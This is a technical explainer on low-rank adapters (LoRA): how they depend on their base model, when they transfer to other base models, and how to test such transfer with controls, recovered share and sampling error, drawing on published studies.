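# Transfer of low-rank adapters to base models they were not trained on

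## What a low-rank adapter is and why it depends on its base model

A low-rank adapter is a small file of weight changes that adjusts a large neural network to one task, style or user. To make one, a developer freezes the weights of a finished language or image model, called the *base model*, and trains a much smaller set of added weights. The method is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in *LoRA* (2021) because ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, which leaves the developer with another full-sized model for each task.

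Adapters are distributed separately from their base models. App developers ship them to phones, training services let customers download them, and people share them in public repositories. This raises no particular worry when the base model is also public. When the owner keeps the base model's weights secret, hardly anyone has the model the adapter was trained on, but whether the adapter is harmless to release still depends on what it contains and what it takes from the base.

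### The layer equation

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the work in a layer consists of multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights. The vectors that the model computes on the way from its input to its output are its *activations*. Take one weight matrix W and the activation x that arrives at it. The base model computes Wx. With an adapter attached, the layer computes

$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

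If W has $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, then A has r rows and $d_{in}$ columns, and B has $d_{out}$ rows and r columns. The product BA therefore has the same shape as W, and the layer can add the two results coordinate by coordinate. The *rank* r is much smaller than the dimensions of W and limits the number of independent directions in the change. The constant α sets the strength of the change.

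LoRA saves space because A and B are thin. Storing an unrestricted change to W would take $d_{in} \times d_{out}$ numbers, while A and B together take $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, that is about 151 million numbers against 98,304 at rank 4. When Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices per layer of GPT-3 at that rank, the file came to 35 MB, against 350 GB for the model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) give a smaller, more recent example in *Heirloom*, a system for carrying a phone user's personal adapter from one base model to the next. Their adapter for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba, has rank 16 and covers every weight matrix that LoRA usually targets. It has 17.4 million parameters, about one per cent of the base model's 1.7 billion, and takes up 35 MB in 16-bit precision.

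Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base. The optimiser then changes only A and B, so the adapter learns a change relative to that particular base model. Each update is calculated by working backwards from the model's output error through the frozen layers, so every number in the adapter depends on the weights of the whole base model, not only those of the matrix it is added to.

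### What the file holds

PEFT, a widely used software library from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, saves an adapter as a weights file and a configuration file. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the weights file contains only the adapter's parameters, each labeled with the layer number and the matrix it modifies. The configuration file lists the targeted matrices and, usually, the rank, α and the base model's name. The name is recommended but not required. When it is included, Hugging Face's loading software uses it to fetch the base model, then applies the adapter.

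Someone who has only these two files can still work out the widths of the base model's adapted layers, because A has one column for each input to the layer and B has one row for each output. If the adapter covers every layer, they can also tell how many layers there are. Without the configuration, they would have to guess how strongly to apply the adapter. The original method multiplies BAx by α/r, but a variant in Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide uses α/√r. When r and α are both 16, the first factor is 1 and the second is 4.

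None of this applies to a merged model. A developer can compute W + (α/r)BA once for every adapted matrix and save the result as an ordinary model, which Hugging Face suggests for recipients who do not have the base. The file is as large as the base model because it contains a slightly altered copy of it. Anyone who has both the merged model and the adapter can recover W by subtracting (α/r)BA, which Hu and colleagues recommend for switching quickly between tasks. The claim that adapters are harmless on their own therefore applies only to unmerged files.

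### Reading and writing activations

An adapter depends on its base model in both steps of computing BAx. The first step multiplies each of the r rows of A with x, the base model's activation. This gives r numbers, each measuring how strongly the activation points in the direction of that row. The second step multiplies each number by the matching column of B, which is a direction in the layer's output, and adds the results to that output.

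Neither of the adapter's matrices contains the activations, x, that the adapter acts on. The base model produces x, and the adapter computes its correction from it. If a different model produces a different x for the same sentence, the correction is no longer the one found in training. This dependence is central to the account in *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for reusing a text model's adapters on a related model that also handles images.

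B also depends on the base model. A direction that B adds to the output has an effect only because later layers of the base model respond to it in a certain way, and the adapter file doesn't include those layers either. The adapter's parts also depend on one another. The matrices attached to layer 20 were trained on activations that the adapter had already altered in layers 1 to 19, so an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer.

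The adapter file contains a correction to the base model's computation, but not the base model itself. If a second model computes nearly the same activations, nearly the same correction should work for it too.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer's activations have two coordinates, and the source model (the base on which the adapter was trained) represents some concept, say "this text is a legal contract", by the activation (1, 0). A rank-1 adapter has learned to respond to that concept. Its matrices are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 2), with B written as a row, and α/r is 1. When the concept is present, A gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, so the adapter adds its full update, (0, 2), to the output.

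The same file can be loaded, unchanged, on two other models. One is a later version of the source model, in which further training has moved the concept to (0.8, 0.6). The other comes from a separate training run and represents the concept as (0, 1).

| Model | Activation for the concept | Result of A | Adapter adds | Adapter adds after rescaling by 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 2) | not needed |
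| Later version | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0, 1.6) | (0, 2) |
| Separately trained model | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

On the later version, the adapter works at 0.8 of its original strength, and multiplying its output by 1.25 restores the full effect. On the separately trained model, its output is zero, so scaling can't restore the effect. The only fix is a change of coordinates, which here means swapping the two entries of A. With A′ = (0, 1), the adapter gives 1 again, its full strength.

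Dinh and colleagues write the general form of this repair as A′ = ATᵀ, where T is a matrix that converts the new model's activations into the old model's. They leave B unchanged. In the example, T swaps the coordinates. If the new model had also swapped the coordinates of the layer's output, B would also have to change, from (0, 2) to (2, 0).

The simple repair, scaling by 1.25, looks better in the example than it should because the example follows only one concept. Suppose the source model had a second concept at (0, 1), which the adapter correctly ignored, and further training rotated everything by the same angle. The second concept is then at (−0.6, 0.8), where A gives −0.6 instead of 0, and the factor of 1.25 increases the error to −0.75. Changing coordinates to A′ = (0.8, 0.6) gives the correct result for both concepts. On the separately trained model, using the unconverted adapter can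 be worse than using none. If that model has the second concept at (1, 0), the adapter responds at full strength to the wrong texts.

The adapter alone is not enough to find the right change of coordinates, T, because its file contains the row (1, 0) but no record of which concept that direction represents in the source model. Dinh and colleagues get T by running both models on the same text and fitting a linear map between their activations, so their method needs the source model as well as the adapter. Real layers also have thousands of coordinates, and a linear map is not guaranteed to relate two models well. Dinh and colleagues describe their map as an approximation whose quality depends on how close the relationship between the models is to linear.

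### The claim and who makes it

"An adapter is no use without its base model" can mean two things.

The strong form of the claim is that the adapter file is useless to anyone who lacks the base model. The weak form is that the file may have some effect on another model, but gives its holder nothing they couldn't have had by training an adapter on an open model.

A single case in which an adapter improves a model it was not trained on refutes the strong form as a general statement, but not the weak form. Testing the weak form requires comparing the transferred adapter with one trained directly on the new model, and choosing what data to train the second adapter on. If both adapters are trained on the same data, the comparison isolates the source model's contribution. If the second is trained only on data an outsider could obtain, the transferred adapter may perform better merely because its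 training data were private. Chen and colleagues point out that a personal adapter retains information from the user's own labels, which no outsider could reproduce by training on public text.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so its training data depends on the model as well as the tasks. A stronger source model generates attempts that a weaker open model would not have produced from the same list of tasks, which makes it harder to give both models the same data.

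*Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) states the strong form most plainly, saying that an adapted model "is tied to its base model and cannot be used without it" and cannot be transferred directly to another base. The paper addresses the problem of a cloud company that retires a base model. The company may have thousands of customers' adapters to replace and may not hold the data to retrain them. The proposed remedy trains a new adapter on the outputs of the old adapted model, which assumes that the company still has the source model. The paper does not consider a stranger who has only the adapter file, so it would be unfair to read the quoted sentence as a security assurance.

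Hugging Face tells users that they need the original model to load an adapter. Hu and colleagues note in a footnote that deployment still requires the 350 GB model. Apple provided a toolkit that let app developers adapt the language model on Apple devices. According to the toolkit's page, *Foundation Models adapter training*, developers had to train a separate adapter of roughly 160 MB for each version of the toolkit. The last version does not work with the operating systems numbered 27 and later, and a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, confirmed that Apple was dropping support for adapters altogether.

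Apple's rule specifies which combinations its software supports, but it is not a measurement of what an old adapter would do on a new model. The documentation is also unclear about how closely an adapter was tied to a particular model version. The toolkit page lists its final version as compatible with operating system 26 as a whole, while Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* reference lists two model versions within that range, one for 26.0 to 26.3 and another for 26.4.

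Proposals for giving outsiders controlled access to closed models would be a natural place to use the claim as a security argument. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the risks of such access into seven categories. None is specific to adapters, though model theft and capability reconstruction are the two most obviously relevant to an adapter file.

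The closest example of having an adapter without access to its base model comes from Tinker, a training service from the company Thinking Machines. Customers write their own training procedures and send instructions to a server, which trains the adapter without giving them the base model's weights. They can then download the adapter. The download shown in Tinker's tutorial contains a configuration and the adapter's weights, but no base weights. Tinker serves open models, so its customers could get the base elsewhere. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies should use the same design internally for their secret models. The author guesses that about 90% of researchers who work on fine-tuning at leading companies run their scripts on machines with access to the weights. They could copy the weights from those machines,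 which a training service would prevent.

That is a good argument for protecting the base model, whether or not adapters are harmless. But a company that adopted the design and let researchers take their adapters with them would be relying on at least the weak form of the claim. The post also counts a model's architecture among the things worth hiding, though its author is unsure how much that matters. An ordinary adapter file reveals some of the architecture, such as the layer widths.

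### How far apart the two models are

In the two-dimensional example, the outcome depended on how far the target model (the one receiving the adapter) was from the source model. In practice, this distance falls into four cases.

| Distance | Example | What changes | Does the file load unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another fine-tune of the same base model | Two companies each train the same open model for their own purposes | Weights, usually by a small amount | Yes |
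| A refresh | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, in Chen and colleagues | Weights, through further training by the developer | Yes |
| A new generation | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, in Chen and colleagues | Layers, vocabulary and weights | No, or only in part |
| Another family | Llama-2-7b to Gemma-7b, in Wang and colleagues | Everything, including the developer and the training data | Not in general |

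A *refresh* keeps the architecture and the vocabulary. Both models in the example have 36 layers and the same 151,936 vocabulary entries, so every matrix in the adapter file has the right shape for the new model. Successful loading is therefore a poor test of compatibility. Chen and colleagues explain that after a refresh, BA no longer matches the inputs that each layer receives.

A new model generation can change the layers and weight matrices that an adapter was trained to modify. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, all with ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to one another. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, and 18 of them use a different mechanism with different weight matrices, so some parts of the old adapter have no matching matrix in the new model. The vocabulary also grows to 248,320 entries and is renumbered. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini differs less from Phi-3.5-mini.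 Both have 32 layers, but Microsoft rearranged the attention components, and only some of the old matrices have a counterpart of the same shape.

The boundaries between these kinds of relationship are not sharp, and the amount of training that separates two models probably matters more than how their relationship is labeled. Dinh and colleagues study Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a related model that also reads images. The two models' language layers correspond closely, but the additional training on images changed the activations enough that Dinh and colleagues build a converter for them.

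### What else the holder has

People who have the file also differ in what else they can use. Open models are available to everyone, so they don't contribute to this difference. There are four situations.

The holder of an adapter may have only its matrices, and perhaps its configuration, with no access to the source model. The strong form of the claim most naturally describes this situation, which is also where the missing coordinates are hardest to supply.

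Someone who has an adapter but not its source model may have access to a related public model. Companies often build private models by further training an open one, and the two may then differ no more than two fine-tunes of the same model do, or than a model and its refreshed version. The adapter's configuration may name the open model. If it does not, the layer names and widths in the adapter file narrow the candidates, although matching shapes do not prove a common origin.

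The holder may be able to send text to the source model and receive answers without seeing its weights. These answers show the behaviour that the adapter produces only if the adapter is attached to the model. A hosted training service could easily offer that kind of access to the customer who trained the adapter.

The holder of an adapter may also have the source model's weights, as a cloud company or a phone does when it replaces its own old model. Wang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Dinh and colleagues all work in this situation. Their methods run the source model at some point, either to answer prompts or to supply activations. A success for any of them therefore shows that an adapter's effect can move to another base model when the old one is still available, but does not by itself show that someone who has only the adapter file could do the same.

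## How to compare two base models and test whether an adapter has transferred

Successful loading is weak evidence that an adapter has transferred. Comparing the two base models' configurations needs the least compute, followed by comparing their weights or activations. Neither comparison can show that the adapter's effect has transferred, which requires testing the target model on the adapter's task and comparing the result with several other runs.

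### Layers, shapes and vocabulary

The first checks are the number of layers, the type of each layer, the shapes of the weight matrices and the vocabulary, in that order. Chen and colleagues list three of the four for these pairs of models:

| Source and target | Layers | Layers with ordinary attention | Vocabulary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 36 to 36 | 36 to 36 | 151,936 to 151,936 |
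| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | 28 to 24 | 28 to 6 | 151,936 to 248,320 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | 36 to 32 | 36 to 8 | 151,936 to 248,320 |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | 32 to 32 | 32 to 32 | 32,064 to 200,064 |

The other layers of the Qwen3.5 models use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each word with all the earlier ones. The lower layer count is a separate problem, because transferring an adapter requires deciding which of the 28 old layers correspond to the 24 new ones.

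The Phi pair passes the first two checks and fails the third. The combined matrix that prepares the inputs to attention changed shape, while the attention output matrix and the two feed-forward matrices did not. A partly loaded adapter can have almost no effect. When Chen and colleagues copied only the parts that fitted, 107 of the new model's 2,555 answers on a film-tagging task changed, and its accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

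Vocabulary comes last because most adapters don't modify it. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 public adapters for the open model Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. Only about 40 of them modify the output layer, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. A different vocabulary doesn't prevent the rest from loading, but it makes the two models' activations harder to compare because the models split the same sentence into different tokens.

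Reading the shapes from the adapter file is safer than trusting the base model's name in the configuration. Liu and colleagues had to discard some public adapters whose matrices did not fit the named base model, and others that contained abnormally large or invalid numbers.

The first pair in the table, a refresh, passes all four checks. None of them detects that the developer changed both the weights and the position encoding, which gives the model each word's position in the text.

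### Similarity of weights

The next check looks inside the matrices. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, a method for converting adapter weights to fit a different model, use a measure called subspace similarity. It starts from the singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, which breaks a weight matrix into input directions (the columns of V), output directions (the columns of U) and the strength with which the matrix connects each pair (the diagonal of Σ). Take the k strongest output directions of the source matrix and of the target matrix. Their similarity is

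$$\Phi = \frac{\lVert U_s^\top U_t \rVert_F^2}{k}$$

The formula sums the squared dot products of every source direction with every target direction, then divides by k. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. The same formula with V in place of U compares the input directions.

Suppose the strongest direction is (1, 0) in the source and (0.8, 0.6) in the target. With k = 1, the similarity is 0.8² = 0.64. With k = 2, it is 1, because any two perpendicular directions span the whole plane. The measure is therefore informative only when k is smaller than the number of coordinates. Even then, two unrelated sets of k directions in a space with d coordinates score k/d on average, so 320 directions out of 1,280 would score about 0.25 by chance.

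Farhadzadeh and colleagues worked mainly with image models. Between Stable Diffusion v1.5 and two models derived from it, most similarities were above 0.8. Between the larger model SDXL and SSD-1B, a compressed version of it, one block scored below 0.4 against the block with the same number but matched a later block better. Layer numbers therefore don't reliably show which layers correspond, even within a family. The paper combines the layer scores into a single transfer cost between 0 and 1, based on the matching of source layers to target layers with the lowest total cost. The transfer cost was below 0.5 within each of two model families and higher between them.

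The measure needs the weights of both models but no text, and neither model has to run. Its weakness is that it keeps only the strongest directions, which may not be the most important ones. Farhadzadeh and colleagues reject a version weighted by strength, because an adapter can amplify features that the base model represents only weakly. The same objection applies to keeping only the top k directions for ordinary adapters, which can use any direction.

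### Similarity of activations

Dinh and colleagues, who retrain the old adapter behind their converter T, propose using the converter's error as a test. Put the two models' activations at one layer, with one row per token of the same text, in matrices X_s for the source and X_t for the target. Fit T on part of the text so that X_t T comes close to X_s. Then measure the error that remains, the residual, on text held out from the fitting. As a proportion it can be written

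$$R(T) = \frac{\lVert X_t T - X_s \rVert_F}{\lVert X_s \rVert_F}$$

Held-out text is needed because T has as many entries as the square of the layer's width, so it can fit peculiarities of the calibration text. Dinh and colleagues fitted T on 461 sequences, about 65,000 tokens, and held out 51. They compare the fitted map with the identity map, which leaves the activations unchanged. R for the identity map measures the error in the inputs a copied adapter would receive, and R for the fitted map measures the error that would remain after conversion.

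This can reverse the conclusion of a weight comparison. If the target has swapped two coordinates, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, the source's strongest direction is (1, 0) and the target's is (0, 1), so their subspace similarity is 0. But a linear map undoes the swap exactly, so the residual is also 0 and conversion would work.

The test runs both models on identical token IDs, so in this form it requires the source model and a shared vocabulary. Dinh and colleagues describe the diagnostic but report no values for it. In a related fit, Chen and colleagues mapped between the Phi models' vectors for 28,701 shared vocabulary entries and found a relative residual of 48.8%. That figure covers only the input vectors, and they used no held-out data.

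A residual also averages over all directions, while a rank-16 adapter reads only 16 of them in each matrix. The error in those 16 could be much larger or smaller than the average.

### The five runs of a sound test

The remaining evidence has to come from the target model's behaviour. Its score with the transferred adapter is hard to interpret alone, so it helps to compare it with four other runs on the same questions.

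| Run | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Target alone | What the target could already do |
| Target with the copied adapter | The result in question |
| Target with a random adapter of equal norm | What any change of that size would do |
| Target with an adapter trained directly on it | How much there was to gain |
| Source with its adapter | Whether the adapter worked in the first place |

A converted adapter needs its own row, since it should beat the plain copy. It should also pass a simpler test: converting it from a model to that same model should change nothing. Chen and colleagues tried this with their own implementation of LoRASuite, a published weight-mapping method. One user's adapter lost 25.8 points of accuracy on its original model after this conversion, so differences between the models couldn't explain its poor result on a new one.

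Too many evaluations leave out the run of the target model without an adapter. Farhadzadeh and colleagues compare transferred adapters with directly trained ones, and in one case the two score 0.332 and 0.331 on a measure of image quality and fit to the prompt. Their tables have no row for the target without an adapter. An unadapted image model can also produce good images that fit the prompt, so the similar scores don't show how much either adapter contributed.

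For a fair comparison, the directly trained adapter should have the same training data as the reused one, a similar size and properly chosen training settings. In their text experiments, Dinh and colleagues trained both adapters on the same data for the same number of steps, but the fresh adapter always had rank 16 while the reused ones had ranks from 8 to 128. They acknowledge that some of the difference in results may come from this. In their image experiments, they copied the reused adapter's shape and replaced only its values, which is the better design.

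Training settings can matter even more. On the upgrade from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, an adapter retrained with the old model's settings scored 53.8% on film tagging, while one trained at a lower learning rate, chosen on validation data, scored 61.2%. Chen and colleagues also carried an adapter over by distillation, training it to reproduce the old model's outputs. It scored 59.5%, which is 5.7 points above the first retrained adapter but 1.7 below the second.

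Someone with only the adapter file, an open model and some test questions can do the first three runs. The fourth needs training data, and the fifth needs the source model. With the first three runs, they could find out whether the adapter helps, but if it didn't, they couldn't tell whether the transfer had failed or the adapter had never worked.

### Why a random adapter belongs in the test

A study by Liu and colleagues gives a good reason to include the random control, even though random numbers seem unlikely to improve a model. The study examined adaptive merging, which adds several existing adapters together and tunes the weight of each on a few examples of a new task. It used 62 tasks with 100 examples each.

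Llama alone averaged 46.7%. An adapter trained directly on the 100 examples reached 65.7%, and merging it with 30 public adapters raised that to 67.5%. When Liu and colleagues replaced the values in those 30 adapters with random numbers, the average was still 67.2%, so the gain is weak evidence that skill transferred from the public adapters. They suggest that most of the gain came from a regularising effect, meaning that merging itself reduced overfitting to the 100 examples.

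Random adapters matched real ones only when the directly trained adapter was in the mix. Without it, adapters chosen for their scores on the task did better than adapters picked from the pool at random. Real adapters also beat random ones when the pool consisted of adapters trained on closely related tasks, but this advantage disappeared as the researchers removed the most relevant ones. All the adapters ran on the base model they were made for, so the study doesn't directly test transfer between models. It does show that a gain after adding an adapter doesn't prove that the adapter's content caused it.

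For a transfer test, the random adapter should have the same rank as the real one, and its product BA should have the same norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). One can draw random A and B for each adapted matrix, then rescale them to match the real adapter's norm. Liu and colleagues matched the spread of values in A and B separately, which does not guarantee that the norms of BA match. A freshly initialised adapter is also unsuitable, because it has no effect until it is trained.

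### Recovered share

Three of the five scores combine into one number, the recovered share:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{transferred} - \text{target alone}}{\text{directly trained} - \text{target alone}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target scores 50% alone, 65% with the transferred adapter, and 70% with a directly trained adapter. The transferred adapter gains 15 points and the directly trained one gains 20, so the recovered share is 15/20, or 75%. A share above 100% means the transferred adapter beat the directly trained one, and the number of points by which it did so is called the *surplus*.

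The recovered share is unreliable when direct training hardly helps. Suppose direct training raises the score only from 50% to 51%. A transferred adapter that scores 51.5% then has a recovered share of 150%, and one that scores 49.5% has a share of −50%, although the two-point difference between them may be noise. If the gain from direct training is not clearly larger than the uncertainty in the scores, the differences in points are worth reporting instead of the recovered share.

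Chen and colleagues report that, on a headline-writing task, their method recovered 78% of the benefit of personalisation after one base-model upgrade and 117% after another. That benefit was only 1.6 points for the first upgrade and 1.3 for the second, on a 0 to 100 scale of word overlap with the user's own headlines. A rerun on the second upgrade moved the score by 0.11 points, enough to change the recovered share by about 8 percentage points.

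These denominators also use the old model with its adapter as the upper reference. If the upper reference is instead the new model with a retrained adapter, as in the formula above, both shares are about 61%, so the apparent contrast between the two upgrades came from the choice of denominator. The retrained adapter is a demanding reference because it was trained on up to 1,000 articles with the user's real headlines, while the transferred adapter used at most 512 unlabelled articles.

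The choice of lower reference matters just as much. In the film-tagging test on Qwen3.5-2B, the model scored 19.9% with no adapter, 38.9% with a general tagging adapter and 56.7% after retraining on the user's own labels. One of the controls scored 43.7%, which is a recovered share of 65% if "target alone" means no adapter and 27% if it means the general adapter. For a claim about the user's personal tastes, 27% is the relevant figure, because the model with the general adapter can already tag films.

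### Sampling error and retraining noise

An accuracy score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. For accuracy p on n independent questions, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 80% measured on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points, so its 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way. Dinh and colleagues use 500 questions per task, and most of their gains on single tasks are below 2 points. They average each gain over four runs, but the runs share the same questions, so averaging does not remove the error that comes from the choice of questions.

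Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than comparing two separate scores, because only the questions where the models differ count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an adapter corrects 30 answers out of 500 and spoils 20. The gain is 2 points with a standard error of about 1.4, so the interval runs from roughly −0.8 to +4.8 points, which is still compatible with no effect.

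When the questions come in groups, it is better to resample whole groups than individual questions. Chen and colleagues test on the histories of 19 users and compute intervals by resampling users. They draw 19 users at random, allowing repeats, and recompute the average. They do this many times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Training also adds noise. When Chen and colleagues trained the same adapter twice with identical settings and data, the two accuracies for a single user and data split differed by an average of 2.35 points for one Qwen upgrade and 2.99 for the other. The mean over all users and splits was much steadier, changing by 0.2 points or less when one method was rerun. A copied adapter needs no new training, so this noise comes from the directly trained adapter it is compared with.

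The experiments by Dinh and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They ran their tasks in four orders, and the gain from reuse on a product-rating task was +5.0, −3.0, +1.0 and +3.8 points. None of these runs started from an adapter learned earlier in the sequence, so the order did not change their starting point. The more likely cause is small numerical differences that changed which training checkpoint was selected. Someone who had done only one of the first two runs would have reported either a clear success or a clear failure, depending on which run it was.

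### Damage that an average can hide

Two models with the same accuracy can get different examples right. The *negative flip rate* is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. On the upgrade to Qwen3.5-2B, retraining raised film-tagging accuracy from 54.3% to 56.7%, but the negative flip rate was 21%. The adapter that Chen and colleagues transferred by distillation was slightly less accurate, at 56.2%, but its negative flip rate was only 14%. That makes it the better result for a user who relied on the old answers, or for a test of whether the old behaviour has transferred.

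The choice of score can also hide losses. On questions about book covers, Dinh and colleagues found that a reused adapter raised accuracy by 5.9 points but lowered macro-F1 by 2.7. Macro-F1 gives every distinct answer equal weight, so the adapter had become better at frequent answers and worse at rare ones.

Multiple-choice tests have a more basic limitation, which is that the usual scoring method doesn't require the model to write anything. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each permitted answer and takes the highest. A model can therefore score well even if its free text has become repetitive or garbled. When a model writes, each word becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can accumulate.

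The training runs of Chen and colleagues are weak evidence of this, though the paper doesn't present them that way. At one learning rate, retraining for four passes over the data instead of one lowered scores on the headline task by 2.1 and 2.2 points on the two Qwen upgrades, about a sixth of their value. At the same learning rate, film-tagging accuracy rose slightly between two passes and four, and was no lower after sixteen. The two tasks used different users and data, so this is not a clean comparison of scoring methods. Still, the difference is reason enough to have the target model write some free text before calling a transferred adapter harmless to it.

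## Loading an adapter on another fine-tune of the same base model

Two fine-tunes of the same base model start from identical weights, so their coordinates keep roughly the same meaning. An adapter trained on one may therefore work on the other without conversion. Direct copying (loading the adapter file unchanged) needs neither the source model nor the adapter's training data.

### Why the two changes can add up

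Let W be the source model's weights in one layer, and W + D the target's, where D is the change from further training. The adapter adds P = (α/r)BA. If the layer receives the same activation x in both models, the target with the copied adapter computes

$$(W + D + P)x = Wx + Dx + Px$$

For the same input x, an adapter with weight update P adds the same Px to a layer's output as it did on the source model. But the earlier layers have changed too, so the layer receives x + e, and the adapter adds Px plus an error, Pe.

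Two consecutive layers show how the error arises. Leaving out the non-linear functions between them, the target with the adapter computes

$$(W_2 + D_2 + P_2)(W_1 + D_1 + P_1)x$$

Multiplying this out gives nine products. One is the source's own output. Three contain D but not P and add up to the effect of the further training. Three contain P but not D and add up to the adapter's effect on the source. The remaining two form the cross term:

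$$P_2 D_1 x + D_2 P_1 x$$

In the first product, the second layer's adapter is applied to an activation that the further training has shifted. In the second product, the second layer's changed weights are applied to the output of the first layer's adapter.

Suppose each layer is a single number, with W = 1, P = 0.1 and D = 0.2. On the source, the adapter raises the output from 1 to 1.21, a gain of 0.21. On the target, the adapter raises the output from 1.44 to 1.69, a gain of 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the cross term. With D = −0.2, the gain would be 0.17.

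Real differences between fine-tunes can be much smaller. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Shadow-FT* that the weights of the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B differ by less than 2% on average. But cross terms accumulate with depth. In a chain of L such layers, where D is a fraction d of the size of W, the cross terms with one P and one D can reach (L − 1)d times the adapter's direct effect if they all point the same way. For 32 layers and d = 0.02, that is 62%, or about 11% if they point in random directions. These figures are rough because real models have non-linear functions between the layers and shortcuts around them.

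### Copying after further training

In *PortLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed copying adapters directly to the new version of a model so that people can keep them when the model changes. They trained rank-8 adapters for seven tasks on the open model Mistral-7B. They also trained Mistral-7B further on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, and loaded the old adapters on the resulting model. They measured performance as the percentage of correct answers.

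| Task | Updated model alone | With copied adapter | With directly trained adapter | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 87.5 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 87% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 82.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 99% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 74.8 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 97% |
| RTE (logical inference) | 75.1 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 95% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 75.1 | 85.0 | 86.1 | 91% |
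| WNLI (pronouns) | 57.7 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 104% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 15.2 | 41.3 | 35.0 | 132% |

Since copying didn't use the source model, these gains refute the strong form of the claim for closely related models. They provide less evidence about the weak form, because the directly trained adapter was slightly better on five of the seven tasks.

The surplus on WNLI means little. Most of the WNLI scores are multiples of 1/71, matching the 71 examples in the public validation set, so a one-point difference is less than one question. The 6.4-point surplus on GSM8K is harder to explain. Khan and colleagues suggest that the further training improved the model's maths and the copied adapter built on that, but the directly trained adapter also used the improved model. Each adapter trained for only one pass over the GSM8K data, and the comparison has no repeated runs, so the directly trained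 one may have turned out badly.

The controls did not include a random adapter. A random change is unlikely to add 14 points on paraphrases, but some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format rather than the task. This is most plausible on GSM8K, where the original Mistral-7B scored 6.4%.

The update was also small, because Khan and colleagues made it with a rank-64 adapter. They repeated the test after training all of Mistral's weights on OpenOrca, and the copied adapters still added 1.7 to 20.7 points. They also tested four of the tasks on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The copied adapter improved the updated model in all twelve cases, though on WNLI with Llama 2 it scored four points lower than on its original base.

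Repeated updates to the model hurt performance more. Between the first and fourth rounds of further training on different datasets, the copied adapter's score fell from 85.0% to 80.2% on WinoGrande and from 41.3% to 31.8% on GSM8K. Most of the WinoGrande loss came from the model itself, whose score without an adapter fell by 3.4 points. On GSM8K, the model's score without an adapter barely changed, so the loss came from the adapter's contribution, which shrank from 26 points to 17. The sentiment classification score stayed at 96.1%.

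### The theoretical argument for copying

Khan and colleagues also offer a proof that copying should work. Let P be the old adapter and P′ the one that direct training on the updated model would produce. Then

$$W + D + P' = (W + D + P) + (P' - P)$$

The first bracket is the model with the copied adapter, and the second is the error from not retraining. Khan and colleagues argue that the error is negligible because it has low rank, while the weight matrix has high rank. On BoolQ, they measured a norm of 16.80 for the first bracket, about 80 times the error's norm of 0.21.

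The error should be compared with the adapter, as ‖P′ − P‖/‖P′‖, rather than with the full weights. Khan and colleagues do not report this ratio. An adapter is usually small beside the weights it modifies, so the same argument would make the adapter itself negligible, yet leaving it off lowers the score on paraphrases by 14 points. If P and P′ had equal norms and were perpendicular, the ratio would be √2, so the error would be larger than the adapter but still tiny beside the full weights.

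Even the better ratio would not settle the question, because two training runs can reach different weights that produce the same behavior. The evidence for copying therefore comes mostly from the experiments rather than the proof.

### Copying and rescaling in ReLoRA

*ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that retrains old adapters after a model update. The researchers first tested copying to see whether retraining was necessary. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles, in that order, for 6,000 steps each. After each stage, they loaded an adapter trained on the original model for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The updated model always did better with the adapter than without it, but worse than the original model with the adapter.

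The model with no adapter is a weak baseline here. In the paper's main experiments, the original Llama without an adapter scored 26.2% on MMLU, where guessing among four answers gives 25%, and it also scored close to guessing on the other five tasks. It probably failed to answer in the required form, a problem that even a badly matched adapter could fix.

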